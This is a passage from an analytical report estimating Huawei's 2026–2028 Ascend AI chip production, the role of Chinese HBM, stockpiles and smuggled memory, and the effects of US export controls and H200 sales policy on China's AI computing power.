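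The main Chinese replacement is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory from which HBM is built. CXMT is good at DRAM and had 10% of the world market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but HBM is harder to make. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides the problem into the DRAM dies, the base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that joins them, each with its own bottlenecks. Taller stacks are also more likely to fail. If each layer had a 90% chance of working, only 43% of eight-layer stacks would work.

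CXMT's actual results are worse than that. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, by the end of 2026. Only 20% to 30% of its output would be usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, its HBM3E performed closer to the older HBM3. A company would not normally start production with yields this low, but Chinese chipmakers need memory so badly that they pay several times the usual price through unofficial channels.

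The 950PR avoids this problem because it doesn't seem to use HBM. Its slower, LPDDR-like memory probably comes from CXMT, which announced two new LPDDR chips in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The 950PR's memory has added more to Huawei's 2026 chip count than Chinese HBM has.

### The estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates production by adding up the sources of memory and assigning each to the chip that can use it. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's FP8 speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The 910C doesn't support FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at FP16. With rounded conversion factors, its median estimate for 2026 works out as follows.

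| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 2026 smuggling | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | | about 880,000 |

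Nvidia's output for the year is an estimated 5.9 million chips, only about four times Huawei's. But Nvidia's chips are much faster, so its output comes to 23 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's total is less than 4% of that. Using the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

The figure of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own shipment plans, but the split between models is much less certain. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks especially doubtful. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Either CXMT has supplied more than it appears to have, or Huawei has found more foreign memory or made fewer 950DTs.

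Huawei's total output doesn't depend much on how much Chinese HBM it gets. If it got none in 2026, its output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. If it got twice as much as expected, output would rise to 1 million, or 4.3%. Epoch AI's assumptions about how slowly CXMT adds capacity, and how long wafers take to become finished chips, reduce the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Without those assumptions, Huawei's output would still be only 5.4% of Nvidia's.

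Foreign memory matters far more. Without the stockpile and the smuggled HBM, Huawei would make 510,000 fewer chips and lose 44% of its computing power for the year. It will have to replace most of this memory in 2027, when the stockpile should be gone.

### Relying on Chinese memory

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Using SemiAnalysis's figures, it assumes that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers take a larger share, and that XMC will make a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sell all of it to Huawei.

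Huawei's output then grows from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's grows to nearly 100 million, so the gap narrows from roughly 200 times to 100 times. The reasons for the gap change a good deal over those two years:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
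| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

By 2028, Huawei would have much more memory but too little computing power for each gigabyte. It could put less memory on each chip, but then it would need more dies from SMIC, and foundry capacity could become the limit again. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers, and would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's total in 2028.

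Launching the Ascend 960DT early does little to increase the total computing power Huawei can produce. The chip has twice the FP8 speed of the 144 GB 950DT but also twice the memory, so Huawei would get the same amount of computing power from the same supply of HBM. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up when it announced the earlier date.

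The model leaves out chips like the 950PR that don't need HBM, so it somewhat understates what Huawei could make from Chinese parts. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of the 950PR a year, its 2028 total would be closer to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is a useful addition for Huawei but still less than 1.5% of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

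The more optimistic case for Huawei depends on China building many more memory plants. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if Chinese companies can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, but only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Some forecasts put China's DRAM capacity at only 1.4 million wafers a month. Epoch AI also had to assume the Ascend 980's speed and memory size because it had no published specifications for the chip.

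### Why the estimates for 2025 disagree

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans put the number at 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire. Epoch AI's later estimate was far higher and close to SemiAnalysis's forecast.

| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
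|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | at most 200,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The higher figures for 2025 are more convincing, because Huawei had enough TSMC dies and Samsung memory to make that many chips. But Epoch AI drew on SemiAnalysis's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kessler may have been counting only chips with dies from Chinese foundries, which would exclude much of Huawei's output. This is a guess, but it would explain most of the difference.

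Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was less accurate. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, so they did not expect Huawei to sell hundreds of thousands of chips that use it. Epoch AI's estimate includes 750,000 chips with HBM, which fits their forecast, and another 750,000 without it.

### Huawei's share of the Chinese market

Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, judging by the data Huawei could collect. Huxiu points out that he gave no percentage and did not explain how Huawei had counted. Xu also said that Huawei could not come close to meeting Chinese demand and had no plans to expand broadly abroad. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had already sold out by August and that Chinese chips still cannot fully replace Nvidia's H200.

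For new sales, Xu's claim is believable. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell limited numbers of H200s to some Chinese customers since February 2026, but these sales brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in data centre revenue in the quarter to July. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is fewer than 36,000 chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so this figure is roughly comparable with Huawei's estimated average output of 220,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. Counting smuggled Nvidia chips would narrow the difference by an unknown amount.

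Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI chip production, measured by computing power. If that share holds for 2026, all Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or less than 5% of Nvidia's output. Cambricon is the most important of the others, and its chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) predicts that the two companies will dominate sales of AI servers in China. Alibaba, Baidu and smaller companies such as MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX also design chips. All of these companies need memory, and several compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

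Some analysts expect Chinese chips to take 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But a share of one year's sales can differ greatly from a share of the chips in use. Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips for years before Ascend was a serious alternative, and many of those chips are still running. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's models still produced most of their text on Western hardware.

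## Whether the export controls are working

The United States has two policies on Chinese AI computing that people often judge as one. It limits what China can make by keeping chipmaking machines, foreign foundries and HBM away from Huawei and its suppliers, and it limits what China can buy by restricting sales of finished chips from Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD. The limits on chipmaking hurt Huawei, but the limits on Nvidia may well help it, since a Chinese company that can't get an Nvidia chip is a likely Ascend customer.

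A government can tighten its controls on either chip sales or chipmaking while loosening the other. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy a much better Nvidia chip than before but left the chipmaking controls in place. Many members of Congress want to tighten both. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill that would limit China's access to the most critical chipmaking machines and parts (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

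Both policies treat computing power as a way to influence AI development. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods that customs officers can count, and only a few companies can make the best ones. McGuire argues that China matches or beats the United States in every other ingredient of AI, including talent and electricity. He also says that the computing power behind a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, if a lab only doubles its chips each year, the share of a leading run it can carry out falls by about half annually.

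### How the limits on Nvidia's sales changed

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of chips that matched or exceeded Nvidia's A100 in both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the A800 and H800 instead. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed criterion. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so it still works well for generating answers from AI models.

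The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, changed its mind in July, and in August agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December Trump offered the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, and raised the government's share to 25%.

BIS set the terms for H200 sales to China in January 2026. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). China could import at most half as many chips as Nvidia sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia had to send the chips through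 the United States so the US government could collect its 25% as a tariff.

Beijing then became the main obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. It agreed in January to import several hundred thousand of them, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but by late February Nvidia had not sold any. By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that Beijing had told them to wait. The financial site Barchart says companies had paused purchases under pressure to favour domestic chips, including Huawei's.

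The first deliveries came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Companies had to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside mainland China, as James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

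A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect two days later. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries because the chips never entered China. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

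Morrison Foerster give the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, or 220 of the newer B300s. Data centres that already provide more than this have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

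The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American buyers. Its tighter checks on foundries could hurt Chinese chip designers, but the country restrictions might help Huawei a little, because a Malaysian data centre waiting for an Nvidia licence has more reason to consider Ascend.

### Approved chips and shipped chips

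News reports give very different figures for the H200 trade, largely because they count different things. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records for Nvidia and AMD. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals covered exports from December 2025 to May 2026.

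Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) names four buyers whose chips add up to about 272,000 of the larger total: Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). The committee singled them out because the Pentagon lists them as Chinese military companies. Their share is 31%, which fits McGuire's complaint that companies on that list received over 30% of the chips.

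McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", but as of 11 May the records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Far fewer chips seem to have been sold than approved.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies applied to export | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | 879,868 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
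| Nvidia sold to China, May to October 2026 | at most about 130,000 |

The last figure is a rough estimate from revenue. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October and less than $0.9 billion in the previous quarter. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the two quarters' sales come to about 130,000 chips. The number in use may be lower, since The Express Tribune reports only that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion at the same price, so Nvidia can't have recorded most of them as sales to China.

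If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have given China about as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The chips Nvidia sold provide about 15% of that computing power.

BIS may not have examined the applications closely. Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", and the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that two companies named in Nvidia's applications were suspected smuggling fronts. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve exports, sometimes over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). Nvidia replied that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and BIS did approve only about a quarter of the chips requested. Beijing's restrictions kept out most of the approved chips.

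### Does keeping Nvidia out help Huawei?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, lobbied for months to be allowed to sell the H200 in China. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argued that without Nvidia, Chinese developers will move to Huawei, their work will improve Huawei's chips and software, and Huawei will then win customers abroad. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, since China provided 20–25% of its revenue before the controls, but the argument still deserves to be considered on its merits.

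Chinese buyers have moved to Huawei, at least for new chips. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in quarterly sales in China is equivalent to about 96,000 H200s, less than half of Huawei's estimated average quarterly output in H100-equivalents. So Eric Xu's claim that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China still looks right, leaving aside smuggled and rented chips.

US limits explain only part of this, because Washington approved far more chips than Beijing let in. Chinese governments also favoured Ascend before the limits existed. Wuhan opened a public AI computing centre built on Ascend chips in 2021, more than a year before the first limits on Nvidia, and other cities followed. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. Nvidia would struggle to win back those customers whatever Washington allowed.

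Engineers still prefer Nvidia's chips. The leading Chinese labs train largely on them, and Chinese companies have even rented them in Southeast Asia. This preference suggests that more Nvidia sales would take some business from Huawei, but also that several years of controls have not yet made Chinese developers loyal to Ascend.

The claim that Chinese developers will improve Huawei's software is more convincing. Software gets better when demanding customers use it and complain. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend presumably showed Huawei's engineers many faults, and its plan to install 160,000 Ascend chips gives both companies a strong reason to fix them. But Huawei still has far fewer developers than Nvidia. It reports 5,270 monthly active developers, while Nvidia counts millions for CUDA, though Nvidia's figure includes people who have registered but may rarely use the software.

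Having more customers does little to help Huawei make more or better chips, because it can't get SMIC an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine or raise the yield of CXMT's memory. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so extra demand mostly raises prices. Higher prices bring in more money for research, but Huawei seems to be limited much more by memory supply than by money.

Huang's argument therefore depends heavily on whether the chipmaking controls hold. While they hold, keeping Nvidia out mostly gives Huawei customers it cannot supply. If CXMT learns to make good HBM in volume, those customers could pay for a rapid expansion, and Huang's argument would be much stronger.

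### Ascend sales abroad

There is little sign so far of Huawei winning foreign markets. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips for a national AI project, but her office soon withdrew the statement. Those chips would have been only 0.2% of Huawei's estimated production for 2026. There is public evidence that Huawei is interested in selling chips in Egypt, but none that it has delivered any.

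Huawei is unlikely to export many chips for now because it doesn't have enough to meet demand in China. Its plan to rent out Ascend 950 systems to foreign customers would let it build a customer base abroad without exporting chips, but would leave fewer chips for Chinese customers.

McGuire argues that selling Nvidia chips to China would increase Chinese competition abroad. In December 2025 he found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI data centre outside China. He thinks the main reason is a shortage of chips, which also helps explain why American cloud companies were outspending Chinese ones by seven to one. With plenty of Nvidia's H200s, Chinese companies could start building data centres abroad.

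He also points to the 35,000 Nvidia GB300s that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025. He says they had half the computing power of all the chips Huawei made that year, which assumes Huawei made 400,000. The more convincing estimate is 800,000, which lowers the share to about a quarter, but that is still a lot for a single order from a small country.

### The case for the controls

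Supporters of the controls argue that the chipmaking limits keep China's own supply small, and that the limits on Nvidia's sales stop China from buying what it can't make. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Huawei's original Ascend 910, which TSMC made in 2019, had about 80% of the FP16 speed of Nvidia's A100, which came out a year later. Since losing legal access to TSMC, Huawei has fallen about four years behind in single-chip speed. Other things changed too, but the 950's smaller dies and the shortage of HBM are the kinds of problems the controls were meant to cause.

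McGuire's forecasts have held up fairly well. He expected Huawei to make under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or about 4–5% on aggressive assumptions, and Epoch AI's later estimate is just under 4%. He was too pessimistic about Huawei's schedule. He did not expect Huawei to have a chip better than the H200 until late 2027, but the company now promises the 960DT in early 2027, which would have about the same FP8 speed as the H200 and twice the memory bandwidth.

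He may also have misread Beijing. He thought it was almost certainly refusing the H20 to get a better chip from Washington. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing kept most of those out too. A simpler explanation is that Beijing wants to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, though it could be holding out for an even better chip.

It is less clear how far the sales limits deny China computing power, because Chinese companies have had other ways to get it. One is smuggling. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, but they evidently haven't met demand, since Huawei's 910C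 sold out.

Legal renting may have been a larger gap, and the November rule closes only part of it. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. That would work for running models, because a company can spread its users across separate groups of chips, but not work well for training a leading model, which needs thousands of chips constantly exchanging data. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, the same weakness that let Huawei get chips from TSMC through another customer.

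Huawei's stockpiles of TSMC dies and Samsung memory have mostly delayed the effect of the chipmaking controls, making them look weaker than they are. The memory is nearly gone, so 2027 will be a better test of whether the controls work.

More efficient models are a harder problem for supporters of the controls. Chinese labs need less computing power each year to reach any given level of ability. American labs can stay ahead by using many of the same methods on far more chips, but the controls can only delay China's progress to a particular level. A delay is useful for preserving an American lead, but less useful for some of the aims BIS gave in 2022, such as limiting surveillance, because many surveillance systems don't need a leading model.

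DeepSeek has repeatedly named a lack of computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 paper that McGuire cites. This is good evidence that chips still matter despite gains in efficiency.

Two US policies have also worked against each other. The United States bans selling HBM to China separately, but it approved sales of the H200, which has 141 GB of HBM, almost as much as an Ascend 950DT. Together, the approved H200s would have contained well over twice as much HBM as all the 950DTs Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Huawei couldn't easily have removed the memory and reused it, but Chinese AI companies would still have benefited from it.

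### What to watch in 2027

Nvidia's halt, the limits on renting chips and the end of Huawei's memory stockpile come within a few months of each other. If Chinese labs depend on Nvidia as much as supporters of the controls believe, the price of renting chips in China should rise and the labs should train fewer or smaller models. If the labs carry on much as before, they probably have more smuggled chips, or are getting more out of Ascend, than outsiders think. The effects of the three changes will be hard to separate.

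Huang's argument would be much stronger if a lab that had used Nvidia chips for years and had no ties to Huawei trained a leading language model on Ascend. Rapid growth in the number of Ascend developers would also support it, but less strongly. If Huawei sold tens of thousands of Ascend chips abroad while Chinese customers were still waiting for them, that would suggest it was willing to give up business at home to win foreign markets.

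If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, the effect on Ascend prices would also be a useful test. A sharp fall would mean that keeping Nvidia out had been helping Huawei. If prices barely moved, China probably has enough demand for both companies, and Nvidia's sales would mostly add to the country's computing power.

The best indicator of whether the chipmaking controls are working is how much HBM China can make. If Huawei's AI chip output grows much faster than Epoch AI's model of Chinese HBM production allows, and Huawei has not found more foreign HBM, the chipmaking controls are failing. In that case, refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China will deny it less computing power and help Huawei more.
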